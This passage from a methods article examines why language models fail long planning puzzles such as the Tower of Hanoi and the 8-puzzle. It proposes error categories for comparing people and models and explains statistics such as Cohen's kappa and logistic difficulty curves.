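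A constant slip rate gives a fairly gradual decline, whereas the published curves drop sharply. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that a constant error rate per token fits long, repetitive tasks badly. Their explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which a language model picks out the relevant parts of the preceding text. Small inaccuracies in attention build up as the text gets longer, and the model writes a wrong token once their sum crosses a threshold. They predict the accuracy a on a task of length c as

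a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where γ and Γ are the incomplete and the complete gamma function, r is a noise rate, and q is roughly the number of ways in which the model can plausibly go wrong. For q = 2, this simplifies to a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). The next table compares this curve with a constant slip rate of one in 1,000, with r chosen so that the two agree at seven disks.

| Disks | Moves | Constant slip rate | Accumulating errors, q = 2 |
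|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 94% | almost 100% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 41% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% | 12% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 3% |

This solver's knowledge of the procedure is the same at ten disks as at six, even though the last column looks like a collapse. Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight tasks with three models and about 200,000 prompts. The formula usually fitted well, but it deviated systematically in some cases and failed completely in one. A good fit shows that a sudden drop in success doesn't prove a sudden loss of reasoning, but it doesn't prove that attention causes the errors, since other mechanisms could produce a similar curve.

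Shojaee and colleagues tested a related explanation, that models fail because they choose each token partly at random, which gives a long answer many chances to go wrong. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which makes a model always pick the most probable token. It still collapsed at eight disks, whereas with randomness restored it solved 18.2% of attempts at that size. This rules out bad luck in choosing tokens but not slips, because a small internal inaccuracy can make the wrong token the most probable one.

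Sinha and colleagues removed planning from the task. They gave models a list assigning numbers to common words, then named words one at a time and asked for the running total. Without written reasoning, the best of the smaller models they tested was nearly perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 steps. Its errors also became more frequent as it went on. Earlier mistakes made later ones more likely, since models made more errors after Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the record of their previous answers. Reasoning models did not show this effect.

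Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers each reasoning model could add up in one go with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If slips came at a constant rate, that would mean about one slip in 9,800, 1,900 and 540 steps respectively. Models released within months of each other can evidently differ almost twentyfold in how reliably they carry out a plan they are given.

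### Telling slips from a lost plan

The position of the first error helps separate the two explanations. If the slip rate is constant, the chance of an error on move 20 is the same whether the puzzle has five disks or 12. In Shojaee and colleagues' results, the first error typically came around move 40 or 50 with eight disks and around move 100 with ten. With 12 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed before move 50, earlier than with ten disks.

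A first error around move 45 corresponds to a slip rate of about 2% per move. At that rate, a model would finish the 31 moves for five disks only about half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always finished them. So its error rate early in the list of moves must have risen with the number of disks. It may have lost track of the larger position or the plan, or started writing moves without working them out, as Chan observed from nine disks on. Raju and Netrapalli's formula can't distinguish between these explanations, because it predicts whether the whole answer is right, not where the first error falls.

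Repeating the problem helps distinguish a slip from a missing plan. A solver that slips will tend to go wrong at different moves in different attempts, while one that lacks the plan will keep going wrong at the same decisions, particularly those that require a new subgoal. The evaluator can then show the solver the position just before its first error and ask for the next move. A solver that merely slipped should usually get the move right this time.

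Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ran a similar test. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves at a time and started each request from the position the previous one had reached, so no single answer was long. They tried three to ten disks, ten times each, and the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. This is strong evidence that output length was not the cause, but weaker evidence of a failure to plan, because eight disks still take 255 moves across all the requests and one slip ruins the solution. At the slip rate implied by its addition score, Gemini 2.5 Pro would finish eight disks about 62% of the time, far more often than it did, but a Tower of Hanoi move may be harder to get right than an addition.

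The same researchers also had two copies of the model take turns and discuss the solution. The copies began to struggle at just four disks. In most failed attempts, they made no illegal moves but went back and forth between positions without getting closer to the goal.

Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, used software to keep track of the disks. After each move, the model saw the new position and its full history, and the software blocked illegal moves. If losing track of the position had been the main problem, this should have helped. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 collapsed with fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They looped, and with eight disks they repeated a sequence they had already tried from the same position about 40% of the time.

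For these two models, the result favours a planning failure over slips, since slips alone would produce detours rather than repeats of the same loop. It also suggests that some of their success with complete lists came from reciting a familiar sequence, which doesn't help once a model has left the standard path. The evidence is limited because Su and colleagues tested only models without reasoning traces in this environment, and ran each test once. A reasoning model might detect the loop.

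*LEAD* (2026) separates these causes better. It gives the model the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, allows no tools, and requires the model to write the resulting position after every move. A program can then check whether the model chose the wrong move or chose the right one but recorded the position wrongly. In another condition, the model receives only the current position and gives one move and the next position, so earlier errors in the text can't affect it. An evaluator could ask people to record their moves and positions in the same format.

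### Do people fail at eight disks?

Both sides of the dispute compared the models with people. Chan writes that a person asked for 1,023 moves would almost certainly make an error and prefer to write a program. Khan and colleagues argue that people also give up on problems that look hopeless, so shorter traces on the largest puzzles might be a sensible response. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who presented Apple's result as evidence of a basic weakness in language models, accepted that many people fail at eight disks but argued that machines should do better.

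None of them cites a measured success rate for people at eight disks, and Shojaee and colleagues tested no people. The closest data come from an experiment by Fansher and colleagues, in which little more than half of the people who couldn't see the board solved the five-disk puzzle within 15 minutes. A perfect eight-disk solution would take an hour at their speed and 21 minutes at the speed of those who could see the board.

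Most people would therefore likely fail at eight disks under the conditions the models faced, with no board, no feedback and a single list of at least 255 moves to submit. Many could probably succeed with real disks, plenty of time and the alternating rule, because that rule requires so little memory. Whether people fail at eight disks may depend on the setting. A small study could settle this by giving one group disks and another a text box, and recording how many people gave up and how many made a mistake.

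### Newer models

The figure of eight disks applies to models from early 2025, and later models can write much longer plans. GPT-5's 1,729-step Miconic plan, mentioned earlier, is longer than the solution for ten disks.

Newer models still fail when plans get long enough, as Gemini 3 Pro did in High Towers once plans ran past about 600 actions. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers nine families of puzzles and models including GPT-5 Pro, describes a sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi once the solution is too long for a model to keep track of the position, as small errors compound. This is much closer to the critics' account than to a loss of reasoning at a particular size. A quoted collapse point needs the model's name and the date, and the number will probably rise as models make fewer slips, even if their planning doesn't improve.

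### A checklist for equal conditions

Before reading a failure as a planning failure, an evaluator should solve every problem with a program to confirm that a solution exists, and should match these conditions for people and models:

- Instructions. Both get the same rules, names and worked example, and learn whether any valid plan counts or only a shortest one.
- Practice. Both get the same number of practice problems. The evaluator asks people whether they know the puzzle, and changes the start, the goal or a rule so that neither side can recite a known solution.
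- Scratch paper. If the model writes a reasoning trace, people get pen and paper. If people must work in their heads, the model answers directly.
- Tools. Either both can run code or neither can. Any extra test of the model with tools gets its own score.
- Feedback. Both see the new position after each move, or neither does. The same applies to warnings about illegal moves and to chances to correct them.
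- Time and token budget. The limit leaves room for the full answer and for several failed attempts in the working. The evaluator reports how many people ran out of time and how many model answers reached the token limit.
- Permission to give a method. The instructions state whether a rule or program is acceptable in place of a move list. If it is, people may describe their rule in words, and the evaluator carries out both kinds of method exactly as written.
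- Giving up. Both may decline or answer that no solution exists, and the evaluator counts these answers separately from wrong plans.

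## Sorting errors into types that fit people and models

Two solvers that fail the same puzzle may have made different mistakes. In the Tower of Hanoi, one may have put a large disk on a small one, while the other made only legal moves but kept returning to earlier positions. Clinical tests usually count broken rules and extra moves, whereas AI researchers count invalid actions, loops and unmet goals, so their published figures are rarely comparable. Comparing people with a model requires one set of error types that the same program or coders can apply to both.

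### Eight types of error

The definitions below assume a puzzle small enough for a program to work out how many moves each position is from the goal. A move brings the solver nearer if that number falls. A mistake that fits several types counts as the first of them listed in the table.

| Type | Definition | Who assigns it |
|---|---|---|
| Broken rule | The solver makes a move that is illegal in the true position, which it has recorded correctly | Program |
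| Lost track of the state | The position the solver records, or is evidently working from, differs from the true one | Program, or coders if the solver recorded no positions |
| Wrong subgoal | The solver states an intermediate position that lies on no shortest route to the goal | Coders find the statement and a program checks it |
| Loop | A legal move returns to a position from earlier in the attempt | Program |
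| Move that looks closer but is wrong | A legal move puts a piece in its final place but brings the solver no nearer | Program |
| Detour | Any other legal move brings the solver no nearer | Program |
| Early stop | The solver stops short of the goal without claiming to have reached it | Program |
| False report of success | The solver states that it has reached the goal when it has not | Program |

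Each failed attempt should get two codes, one for its first error and one for how it ended. Early stops and false reports are usually endings. Refusals, expired time limits and unreadable answers are also endings, but they are not planning errors.

The first legal move that brings the solver no nearer to the goal is an error if only a shortest plan counts as success. If any valid plan counts, the solver can still recover from that move, so the evaluator should apply the error types for legal moves only to attempts that never reach the goal. The evaluator should also be more cautious about calling the first detour the cause of the failure.

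A program can separate the first two types only if people and models write down the position after each move, as models did in *LEAD*. Both groups should also say at the end whether the puzzle is solved. Otherwise, if the answer format allows only a list of moves, every wrong answer looks like a claim of success.

Some ways of breaking the rules in a physical test are impossible in a typed list of moves. In *Evaluation of children with ADHD on the Ball-Search Field Task*, a child breaks a rule of the Tower of London by holding more than one ball, putting a ball on the table or trying to place one on a full peg. Only the third is comparable with a model's illegal moves.

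For every legal error, the program should also record whether the right move at that point involved a goal-subgoal conflict. People and models could make the same number of detours even if only people's detours cluster at these conflicts.

### Coding one failed plan

*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) includes a model's failed plan for the 8-puzzle. The puzzle has eight numbered tiles and a gap on a three-by-three grid, and a tile next to the gap can slide into it. The goal is to have 1 2 3 in the top row, 4 5 6 in the middle row, and 7 8 and the gap in the bottom row. The model listed 18 moves, each given as the tile to slide, and the table shows them up to the first illegal one.

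| Move | Tile | Board afterwards, row by row | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 6 2 1 / _ 7 3 / 5 4 8 | |
| 1 | 5 | 6 2 1 / 5 7 3 / _ 4 8 | Legal |
| 2 | 4 | 6 2 1 / 5 7 3 / 4 _ 8 | Legal |
| 3 | 7 | 6 2 1 / 5 _ 3 / 4 7 8 | Legal |
| 4 | 2 | 6 _ 1 / 5 2 3 / 4 7 8 | Legal |
| 5 | 6 | _ 6 1 / 5 2 3 / 4 7 8 | Legal |
| 6 | 5 | 5 6 1 / _ 2 3 / 4 7 8 | Legal |
| 7 | 2 | 5 6 1 / 2 _ 3 / 4 7 8 | Legal |
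| 8 | 1 | No change | Illegal: tile 1 is in the corner, diagonal to the gap |

The first seven moves need no error code, because they repeat no position and any valid solution counted. Move 8 is the first error. The model wrote down no positions, so a program could label the move only as illegal, but the rest of the plan shows the likely cause. It continues with tiles 3, 6, 2, 5, 1, 2, 5, 4, 7 and 8. If the solver slides tile 6 down before move 8, that move and the ten after it are legal and solve the puzzle. The model was evidently working from a board on which tile 6 had already moved, but had left that move out of its list. The right code is therefore "lost track of the state", which is an execution error.

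The model's next answer supports this. Schepanowski and Ling showed it the board as it stood before the illegal move, named the offending tile and said the shortest solution was 12 moves long. The model answered with tile 6 followed by the same 11 moves.

The model made one mistake in this plan, but a count of every error would be higher and would depend on how the checker handles that mistake. A checker that skips illegal moves finds nine errors in 18 moves. A checker that swaps the named tile with the gap even when the move is illegal finds five, and the plan then ends with tiles 2 and 5 in each other's places.

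Total error counts also favor solvers who can see the board. A person who skips a move with real tiles notices at once, but if a solver commits to a full list of moves, the mistake affects the rest of the plan. To look for a second, independent error, the evaluator should put the solver back in the last correct position and let it continue.

### Checking that coders agree

Programs can assign most of the codes, but finding subgoals in a reasoning trace, or in a recording of someone thinking aloud, requires judgement. Two people should code the same attempts independently. If the transcripts can be made to look alike, the coders should not know which ones came from a model.

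The share of attempts on which coders agree can be misleading, because two coders who use one code most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two coders sort 100 errors into "lost track of the state" and "wrong subgoal". Each uses the first code 80 times, and they agree on 78 errors. The proportion they would be expected to agree on by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.78 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.31, which is poor. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers often look for at least 0.7 or 0.8.

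The evaluator should calculate kappa separately for people and for models, because a high combined figure could hide unreliable codes for people. Subgoals may be clear in a model's trace but harder to identify when a person says only "this one over there". It also helps to check a sample of the program's codes by hand.

### What people get wrong on tower tests

Healthy adults rarely break the rules when they can see and handle the disks. The tower test in the Delis–Kaplan system, a widely used set of clinical tests, has nine problems with up to five disks and shortest solutions of 1 to 26 moves. According to *Normative Data for the D-KEFS Tower Test in Greek Adult Population* (Tsatali, Eleftheriadou and colleagues, 2025), people aged 12 to 59 in the American norms typically break no rules in the whole test. Younger children and older adults average two or three violations.

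In the same norms, the average time before the first move is 4.6 seconds. Clinicians take a much faster start as a sign of impulsivity, while a slow one can reflect depression, fatigue or lack of effort. Tsatali and colleagues also describe a 2022 analysis by Trakoshis and colleagues, who found that first-move time, broken rules and extra moves are three separate factors. People who started faster tended to make more extra moves, but people who broke more rules did not tend to make more of them. An evaluator therefore can't estimate how often people break rules from how efficiently they plan.

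Many computerised versions of planning tasks block illegal moves, so nobody knows how often people would have made them. In the computerised Tower of London study by Köstering and colleagues, the score was the number of problems solved in the fewest moves, which by itself doesn't show how often people tried to break a rule. *Assessing Planning Ability Across the Adult Life Span* (2019) provides norms for another computerised version, from 7,703 people aged 40 to 80 in Germany. These norms are a far better baseline for accuracy than most AI studies have, but they can't be used to work out how often people attempt illegal moves. Software can be designed to record violations. For example, the Tower of Hanoi program used in *Individual differences in control of language interference in late bilinguals* added 100 error points for each one.

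Human rule-breaking also depends heavily on the version of the puzzle: in the monster puzzles, more than a third of people's moves were illegal.

Errors at goal-subgoal conflicts are among the best-documented human errors. In 1995, the psychologists Vinod Goel and Jordan Grafman tested patients with prefrontal cortex damage on the Tower of Hanoi and argued that the patients had trouble with these conflicts in particular, not with planning in general. *Problem Solving as Probabilistic Inference with Subgoaling* reproduces this kind of deficit in a computer model. Of its two seven-move problems, the one that requires more counterintuitive moves is harder, especially for a solver that chooses whatever looks most like the goal.

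Healthy adults make similar mistakes on the Tower of London problems with traps, described earlier. In the table, falling into a trap counts as a move that looks closer to the goal but is wrong.

Evidence about loops is much weaker because the usual scores don't separate them from detours. The Delis–Kaplan score is the number of moves a person made divided by the minimum number needed. Someone who makes 14 moves on a seven-move problem scores two, whether they took a longer route or went back and forth between two positions. Existing data from computerised tests that store every move could show how often people loop, without testing anyone new.

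Some people also stop early. On the Delis–Kaplan test, a ratio close to zero identifies what clinicians call a minimal responder, someone who makes hardly any moves. This is more likely to reflect low effort than poor planning, so evaluators should check the human data for minimal responders before calling a model's early stops unusual.

A person's tower score is a weak basis for describing their errors. *The cooking task* gives a reliability of only 0.44 for the main Delis–Kaplan tower score, on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with over 0.70 for the German test. The Delis–Kaplan version also shares only 22% of its variance with the Tower of London, so human error rates should come from the same puzzle that the model attempts.

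### What models get wrong

#### Broken constraints and unmet goals

*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave models 1,280 planning problems from 21 domains and ran each plan through a checker. It sorted failures into plans that broke a constraint, plans that satisfied every constraint but missed the goal, and other errors such as unreadable answers. The paper reports each type as a share of all problems. The table converts these figures into shares of the classified failures.

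| Model | Released | Problems solved | Broke a constraint | Missed the goal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9% | 89% | 4% | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 21% | 36% | 56% | 8% |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 13% | 79% | 7% | 14% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 59% | 43% | 43% | 13% |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 44% | 90% | 7% | 3% |

Accuracy doesn't predict the mix of errors. DeepSeek R1 solved twice as many problems as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet most of its failures were illegal plans, while most of Claude's were legal plans that didn't reach the goal. A model that gets better at following constraints can also appear to get worse at reaching goals, because a plan that breaks a constraint and misses the goal counts only as a constraint error.

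The label "broke a constraint" still combines two types of error from the scheme. A separate test suggests that losing track of the state contributed to the broken constraints. Yao and colleagues gave models complete records of actions and positions and asked for the state at a particular step. GPT-4o and o1-mini, which often broke constraints, were also less accurate than o1 on this task. In board games, illegal moves became more common from tic-tac-toe to chess.

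#### Loops in the 8-puzzle

Schepanowski and Ling gave 50 random 8-puzzles to Llama 3.1 8B (2024) and to three models from 2025: GPT-5-Thinking, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5-Thinking solved 30% with its best prompt, which included worked examples of a search. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle across all three prompts and Llama solved none, mostly because of invalid moves.

They then asked for one move at a time and listed the legal moves. No model solved any puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every attempt, Gemini in 92% and Llama in 86%. GPT-5-mini usually avoided loops but reached the 50-move limit in 68% of its attempts. On average it made nearly 47 valid moves, which brought the tiles a total of only about six squares closer to their places.

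Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models plan badly even when they don't have to work out which moves are legal. But GPT-5-Thinking did better without this help, so the new format must have removed something that had helped the model. The program asked the model afresh after each move and told it only its previous move, so it couldn't continue a plan or recognise a position from five moves earlier. It also ended the attempt at the first repeated position, so the model couldn't recover. A person with no memory of the last few moves would probably repeat positions too.

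Lack of history can't explain every loop, since the models that Su and colleagues tested looped even when given their full history. But those models wrote no reasoning traces, so it's unclear whether GPT-5-Thinking would loop if it were given its history.

#### When another module checks the rules

*Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and Momennejad, 2023) describes MAP, a planner that divides the work among separate copies of GPT-4, a model from March 2023. One copy proposes moves and another checks them against the rules. Other copies choose a subgoal, predict the next position, estimate how promising it is and determine when the planner has reached the goal.

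On a text version of the Tower of Hanoi, GPT-4 alone solved 11% of three-disk problems, and 30% of its moves were invalid, rising to 50% with four disks. MAP solved 74% of the three-disk problems and made no invalid moves. When Mondal and colleagues removed the copy of GPT-4 that checks moves against the rules, invalid moves rose to 31%. So GPT-4 could apply the rules when its only job was to check moves, but broke them when it also had to plan. An evaluator can test for this by showing the solver its own illegal move and asking whether the rules allow it.

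With illegal moves gone, only planning errors remained. In one run, MAP failed on six of 24 problems. All six failures included moves that made no progress, five included loops, and two began with a wrong subgoal. These labels overlap, so they add up to 13, and it is unclear which error came first in each attempt. Six failures is also a very small sample. By the Wilson formula given earlier, two out of six is compatible with a true share from 10% to 70%.

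#### One category for most failures

*PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 467 realistic tasks, such as rostering staff, allocating materials and planning routes. The best model, GPT-5.4 (2026), met every requirement on 63% of the tasks at its highest reasoning setting. Each failure, apart from refusals and blank answers, was assigned one main error type.

Wrong calculations or assignments made up 60.9% to 83.5% of failures, depending on the model. Omitted constraints accounted for 4.2% to 19.9%, and failures to track the state for 5.3% to 11.3%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models mainly struggle to make correct decisions under constraints. But their largest category covers errors in arithmetic, timing, scheduling, allocation and logic. It would include both execution errors, such as adding up a nurse's hours incorrectly, and planning errors, such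 as giving the nurse a shift that leaves nobody to cover the night.

Reporting each type of error as a share of a model's failures also makes strong models look worse on rare types. State-tracking errors made up 11.3% of GPT-5.4's failures, the highest share of any model, and 6.3% of those of the much weaker Qwen3-32B, from 2025. But GPT-5.4 failed only about 37% of the tasks, while Qwen3-32B failed nearly all of them. As a share of all tasks, state-tracking errors were about 4% for GPT-5.4 and 6% for Qwen3-32B.

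#### Choosing a move and updating the board

*LEAD* most clearly separates errors in choosing a move from errors in recording its result. Most of the errors o4-mini (April 2025) made in the Tower of Hanoi were wrong moves, while most of its errors in Checker Jumping were wrong updates to the board. A model's main weakness can therefore differ between puzzles.

In Checker Jumping, when a red checker joined a long row of red checkers, o4-mini often left one out, so its new board was too short. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, tended to add an extra blue checker to a long blue row. Tower of Hanoi disks have different numbers, which probably makes them easier to copy correctly. The paper suggests numbering the checkers too, which would be a good test of whether the notation causes the errors.

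The errors were also concentrated on particular steps. With 12 or more checkers on each side, o4-mini got some steps wrong more than half the time but almost never failed on most others. Different models had trouble with largely different steps. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step.

### Humanlike, alien or unknown

Wrong moves that seem to bring the goal closer would be the most humanlike errors a model could make, since people with and without brain damage make them at predictable points. None of these five model studies counts them. Some of the loops may include such errors, because a solver that avoids leaving a tile out of place can keep moving it away and straight back. Coding the first error in each attempt, and checking whether it came at a goal-subgoal conflict, would show how often models make these errors.

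A model's illegal moves seem alien compared with the results of adults using real disks, but much less so compared with the monster puzzles, where people's rate of illegal moves was similar to GPT-4's 30% on three disks. But GPT-4 could reread the rules in its prompt, so people in the comparison should have them on a card. If they still break the rules about as often, there is little reason to call the model's errors alien.

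Leaving out one of a dozen identical checkers also seems alien, since a checker can't vanish from a real board. But people typing "R" 12 times in a row might make the same mistake, and nobody appears to have compared them with models on this task. A better test is where the errors occur, because each model's errors are strongly concentrated on particular steps, which differ from model to model. If people make such mistakes mainly in the longest rows, while a model fails at one row of 11 and copies rows of 12 correctly, the patterns differ even though the individual errors look the same.

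There is too little human data to say how people and models compare on loops and false reports of success. Schepanowski and Ling note that models often present a wrong solution as if it were correct, but their main prompt allowed only a final list of moves, so the models could not express doubt. People also submit wrong plans, and 11 of the 50 people in Valmeekam and colleagues' Blocksworld test failed to give a valid one. A fair comparison would require asking both groups how confident they are before they learn the result.

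Wrong subgoals are the hardest type of error to compare because the solver has to reveal its intentions. People can think aloud, as they did in a study of ARC-AGI-3 discussed later, and a model's reasoning trace may contain similar statements. Both records are incomplete, so a solver may have had a subgoal that doesn't appear in them. Asking each solver to name its next intermediate position before it moves would give more comparable data, although the question might improve the planning of both.

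## Testing whether people and models find the same problems hard

Two solvers can make the same kinds of error on different problems. For example, one may take detours mainly on problems with traps, while the other takes them mainly on long problems without traps. An evaluator can test whether people and a model struggle with the same problems by comparing how quickly their success rates fall with depth, how hard each problem is for both, and how often they fail the same ones. All three comparisons need the crossed design described earlier, in which the model attempts the same problems as the people.

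### Comparing difficulty curves

A difficulty curve shows how a solver's success rate changes with search depth. A common way to describe one is to fit a logistic curve,

P(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(h − d))),

where P(d) is the chance of success at depth d, h is the depth at which the solver succeeds half the time, and s is the steepness of the decline. Each extra move of depth multiplies the odds of success by e^(−s).

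Solver A's score in the first example fell from 20 out of 20 at depth one to 6 at depth five. The best-fitting curve for A has h = 4.2 and s = 1.1, so each extra move cuts the odds of success to about a third of their previous value. Solver B's best-fitting curve is flat (s = 0). The 95% intervals for s run from about 0.6 to 1.6 for A and from −0.3 to 0.3 for B, so 20 puzzles per depth are enough to tell the two solvers apart.

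Suppose people have A's curve. A model with the same steepness but h = 6.2 declines two moves later than people do. It solves 55% of puzzles at depth six, where people solve 12%. A model with h = 4.2 and s = 3 has the same halfway point as people but declines much more abruptly. It solves 97% at depth three and 8% at depth five, compared with 79% and 29% for people. This abrupt decline would fit a solver that looks a fixed number of moves ahead. Comparing only the level of the curves would make the second model look more humanlike than the first.

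To test whether the slopes differ, the evaluator can fit one logistic regression to both groups, with terms for depth, group and their product. The product's coefficient is the difference between the slopes. The slopes may still differ even if this coefficient isn't significant, so the evaluator should also report its confidence interval.

Averaging across people can distort the human curve. If half the people solve everything up to depth two and the other half everything up to depth six, the group's success rate falls in steps from 100% to 50% to zero. A logistic curve fitted to these averages declines gently, although every individual has a sharp limit. Köstering and colleagues reanalysed Tower of London data from a mixture of this sort. A better method is to fit a curve for each person, or a regression that lets level and slope vary between people, and then see where the AI model falls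 among them.

Slips and guesses also change the shape of the curve. A solver that slips on 10% of puzzles at every depth never gets above 90%, so fitting a curve that starts at 100% on easy puzzles will make the solver's decline look too gradual. If the answer is a single move chosen from three, guessing keeps success from falling below a third. The evaluator can add an upper and a lower limit to the formula, but estimating them takes many very easy and very hard puzzles.

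### Correlating difficulty problem by problem

People and a model can have identical curves and still have difficulty with different depth-four problems. To check, the evaluator calculates the share of people who solve each problem and the share of the model's attempts at it that succeed, then correlates the two across problems.

Researchers should correlate human and model performance separately at each depth, or hold depth constant statistically. If the problems take from one to nine moves to solve, almost any two solvers will do better on the shorter ones, so the correlation will be high even if they disagree about which problems are hard at a given depth.

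The correlation also depends on how precisely the evaluator has measured each problem's difficulty. A standard check is to split the participants into two random halves, calculate each problem's result in each half, and correlate the two sets of results. Because each half has fewer people, the Spearman–Brown formula converts this correlation r into an estimate for the full group, 2r/(1 + r). Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, did this for two Italian experiments in which 60 people each judged the meaning of invented words. The corrected values were 0.85 and 0.90, so the differences between items were not just chance.

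If the human results have reliability R₁ and the model's have reliability R₂, the observed correlation between them will on average be the true one multiplied by √(R₁R₂). With reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.50 suggests a true one of about 0.72. Without the reliabilities, readers can't tell whether a correlation of 0.50 reflects moderate agreement or strong agreement obscured by unreliable measurement.

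Outside planning, Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, compared people and models on choosing the best explanation for incomplete evidence, which is called abductive reasoning. 120 people and eight models read the beginning and end of short stories and chose which of two events better explained what had happened in between. Across 160 items, the share of people who chose correctly had a correlation of 0.67 with the share of models that did, with item length held constant. People were right 85% of the time on items that at least three quarters of the models got right, and 49% of the time on items that at least three quarters got wrong.

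Arthur takes these shared errors as evidence that the models were reasoning about the stories rather than recalling answers. But 49% is about what people would score by guessing between two options, so the official answers to some of these items may be doubtful.

### Error consistency

Correlations describe groups. Error consistency describes two individual solvers, and measures how often they succeed and fail on the same problems beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured it with Cohen's kappa, the statistic used above to compare two coders. If the solvers succeed on shares p₁ and p₂ of the problems, and independently of each other, they will both succeed or both fail on a share

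expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

As before, κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose a person and a model each solve 78 of 100 Blocksworld problems, which is the success rate of the people Valmeekam and colleagues tested. By chance, they would be expected to agree on 0.78 × 0.78 + 0.22 × 0.22, or 65.7%, of the problems. If they actually agree on 70, κ = (0.70 − 0.657)/(1 − 0.657), or about 0.13. This agreement is only slightly above chance, since seven of the 22 problems each solver failed were the same, and chance would produce about five.

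With 100 problems, two unrelated solvers of this accuracy will often get a κ between −0.2 and 0.2, so 0.13 could easily be chance. The evaluator would need about 500 problems for an 80% chance of detecting a true κ of 0.13. Averaging over many people helps, but it can't fully replace a larger set of problems because everyone attempts the same ones.

#### Why the comparison needs pairs of people

A κ of 0.13 looks poor on a scale that ends at 1, but people don't reach 1 with each other either. Suppose that 95% of people solve each problem in one half of a set and 61% solve each problem in the other half, for an average of 78%. Everyone in this group finds the same problems hard. For two such people, κ is on average the variance of these success rates divided by p(1 − p):

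0.17² / (0.78 × 0.22) = 0.17.

Agreement is low because luck largely decides which of the harder problems a given person fails. A model with a κ of 0.13 would be about three quarters as consistent with people as people are with each other. Luck matters much less in group averages. If two separate groups of 50 people attempted these problems, their success rates on each problem would correlate at about 0.91, so the same data can produce a low κ and a high item correlation.

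The evaluator should therefore calculate κ for every pair of people, then for the model paired with each person, and compare the two averages. The model should get one attempt per problem, as each person does, because a majority vote over 25 attempts would remove much of the chance variation in its results. The model's average can be higher than the human average. For example, a model that failed only problems from the harder half of this set would have a κ of 0.22 with individual people, which is higher than the average κ between people.

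Geirhos and colleagues made this comparison for image recognition. Ten people and a range of neural networks classified 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average κ was 0.331 between people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble primate vision, had a κ of 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50. The two networks failed on largely the same images, which were different from the ones people failed on.

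Geirhos and colleagues conclude from such results that people and these networks very likely use different strategies. Their argument depends on the agreement between people, because if all the problems in a set were equally hard, luck would decide who failed which, and κ would be about zero even for two people using the same strategy. A high κ doesn't prove that a strategy is shared, either. Two programs can sort a list by different steps and produce identical results, and the two Tower of Hanoi procedures described earlier also reach identical results by different steps. Showing a common cause therefore takes further tests.

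#### Where kappa says little

Kappa becomes unstable or uninformative when a solver solves nearly all or almost none of the problems. The table gives calculated kappa values for two solvers and 100 problems.

| Success rates | Expected agreement | Highest possible κ | Change in κ from one more shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 60% | 52.0% | 1 | 0.04 |
| 78% and 78% | 65.7% | 1 | 0.06 |
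| 78% and 95% | 75.2% | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 98% and 98% | 96.1% | 1 | 0.51 |
| 78% and 100% | 78.0% | 0 | None possible |

When both solvers succeed 98% of the time, each fails only two problems, and a single shared failure moves κ by half its range. κ is just as sensitive when both fail almost every problem. When one solver solves everything, κ is zero regardless of the other's results. The third row matters most for current models. A model that solves 95% of the problems can't have a κ above 0.31 with a person who solves 78%, even if it fails only where that person fails. The evaluator should choose problems on which people and the model have similar, moderate success rates, and report the highest possible κ when those rates differ.

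Mixing shallow and deep problems inflates κ. If two solvers each solve 95% of shallow problems and 30% of deep ones, and their errors are otherwise independent, κ will be 0.45 over an equal mix of both, even though it is zero within each depth. As with item correlations, κ is most informative when calculated separately for each depth and then averaged.

Geirhos and colleagues make two practical points. Giving each person a different random order matters especially here, because people who all tire towards the end of the same list will fail the same late problems. The measure also records only whether an answer was right, so two solvers who fail a problem in completely different ways count as agreeing. Sorting the errors into types, as described above, distinguishes these failures.

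### Wrong answers on grid puzzles

Nobody seems to have applied all these measures to people and current models on a planning task. Two studies from 2026 come close, but their tasks didn't involve putting a series of moves in order. One used puzzles that require finding a rule, and the other asked for single judgements about everyday events.

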